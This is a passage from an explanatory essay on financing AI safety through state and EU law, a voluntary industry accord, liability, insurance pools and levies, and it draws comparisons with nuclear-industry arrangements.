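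New York passed a similar law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final text leaves out the audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. The new office could still ask for more detail about how companies carry out their safety plans.

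Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that aimed to block state regulation of AI, according to the Associated Press. The order can't repeal state laws by itself, but Congress could override them.

The EU comes closest to regulating resources. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories' top management must ensure that the people responsible for managing the most serious risks have appropriate staff, money, information and compute. Under the code, about 20 working days is enough time for most evaluations.

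The word "appropriate" is vague, but it gives the EU's AI Office a reason to ask how many chips a safety team has and who refused the team's last request. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act up to 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion. It is still uncertain whether the Commission is willing to use this power, and a developer could reasonably argue that it had judged its own needs correctly.

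Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the 308-word White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. They agreed to have controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

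Unlike the state laws, the accord mentions a team. But a company could satisfy it with a team of two people, and the executives it checks could still cut its budget. Because of this problem, NASA eventually had to fund its safety authorities from outside the projects they checked. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality, because the accord doesn't define who may audit or what counts as independence. An auditor might even have helped design the controls it was checking. Desai runs the audit firm Schellman, which could gain business from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these terms undefined, and a company can save money by choosing a narrow audit.

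David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety employee, told AP that the accord is "no substitute for hard law". Companies can withdraw from it at any time, and the White House didn't say how it would monitor them. The best argument for the accord is that it may get companies used to audits that a later law could require. Its text allows for that possibility, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

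### Liability and insurance

Liability can increase safety spending by making a company bear more of the harm from an accident. In the earlier example, a company that expected to lose $2 billion in an accident did best to spend $69 million on safety. If courts made it bear $10 billion of the $20 billion total harm, the best amount would rise to about $150 million (50 × ln 20, by the same formula). Regulators would not have to decide which research counts as safety, because the company would gain by choosing whatever reduced the risk most.

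That depends on victims winning their cases and on the company being able to pay. If victims could prove the cause only half the time, or if the company had only $5 billion, it would do best to spend $115 million on safety. Once the damages from a catastrophe exceed everything the company owns, extra liability gives it no further financial reason to spend more.

The law is also unsettled. A victim may have to show which company's model caused the harm and what the developer should have done differently. The EU withdrew a proposal on AI liability in 2025, but a revised directive that treats software as a product applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. It lets people claim for injury or damaged property without proving the maker was careless, though they still have to show the product was defective.

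Insurance could turn a distant risk into a yearly bill. If an insurer charged a developer $20 million less for good monitoring, the developer's finance chief could count that saving now. Caskey and Ozel's finding about insurance premiums and workplace injuries is consistent with this.

Insurers need records of past losses to set a price for AI coverage, and few such losses have occurred. They also fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI error. If the errors are unrelated, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and very rarely more than $20 million. If all the hospitals use the same model and it fails at all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of 100. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs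 far more money in reserve in the second case.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that insurers including Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. Exclusions leave developers and their customers to bear the losses. That can encourage a rich company to be careful, but a poorly financed one may go bankrupt after an accident.

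The nuclear industry solved part of this problem with a shared pool. Each US plant carries $500 million of insurance, and if an accident at any plant costs more, every operator contributes up to about $160 million for each of its reactors. This gives operators a reason to care about each other's safety. With nearly 100 reactors, the pool can provide about $16 billion. Five frontier developers would have to promise more than $3 billion each to match it, and even that might not cover a serious AI accident. The nuclear scheme also limits the industry's total liability, which weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

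### Levies

A levy raises money for safety whether or not anyone can prove harm. New York's RAISE Act includes a small one, under which large developers will share the cost of running the law's disclosure system, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. If the system cost $10 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay $2 million. The levy could keep a regulator open when the state budget is tight, but it wouldn't change how much a developer spends on its own safety teams.

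A larger levy could pay for research. One per cent of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the first nine months of 2026 would have been $188 million, more than twice the yearly budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. A levy would be easier to collect than a spending floor would be to enforce, because the company's accounts already show the amount to tax.

A flat levy on compute would also make safety experiments more expensive, and a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one with the same number of chips. The government could refund the levy on compute that companies use for safety research, but it would then have to decide which research qualifies, and companies would again have a reason to relabel other work as safety research.

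Collecting the money doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it well, either. From 1983 to 2014, US nuclear plants paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards a permanent store for their used fuel. The fund grew to tens of billions of dollars, but political opposition stopped the project, and the country still has no permanent store. Unlike the trusts for closing reactors, this fund belongs to the federal government, so the plants' owners can't use it to build a store themselves.
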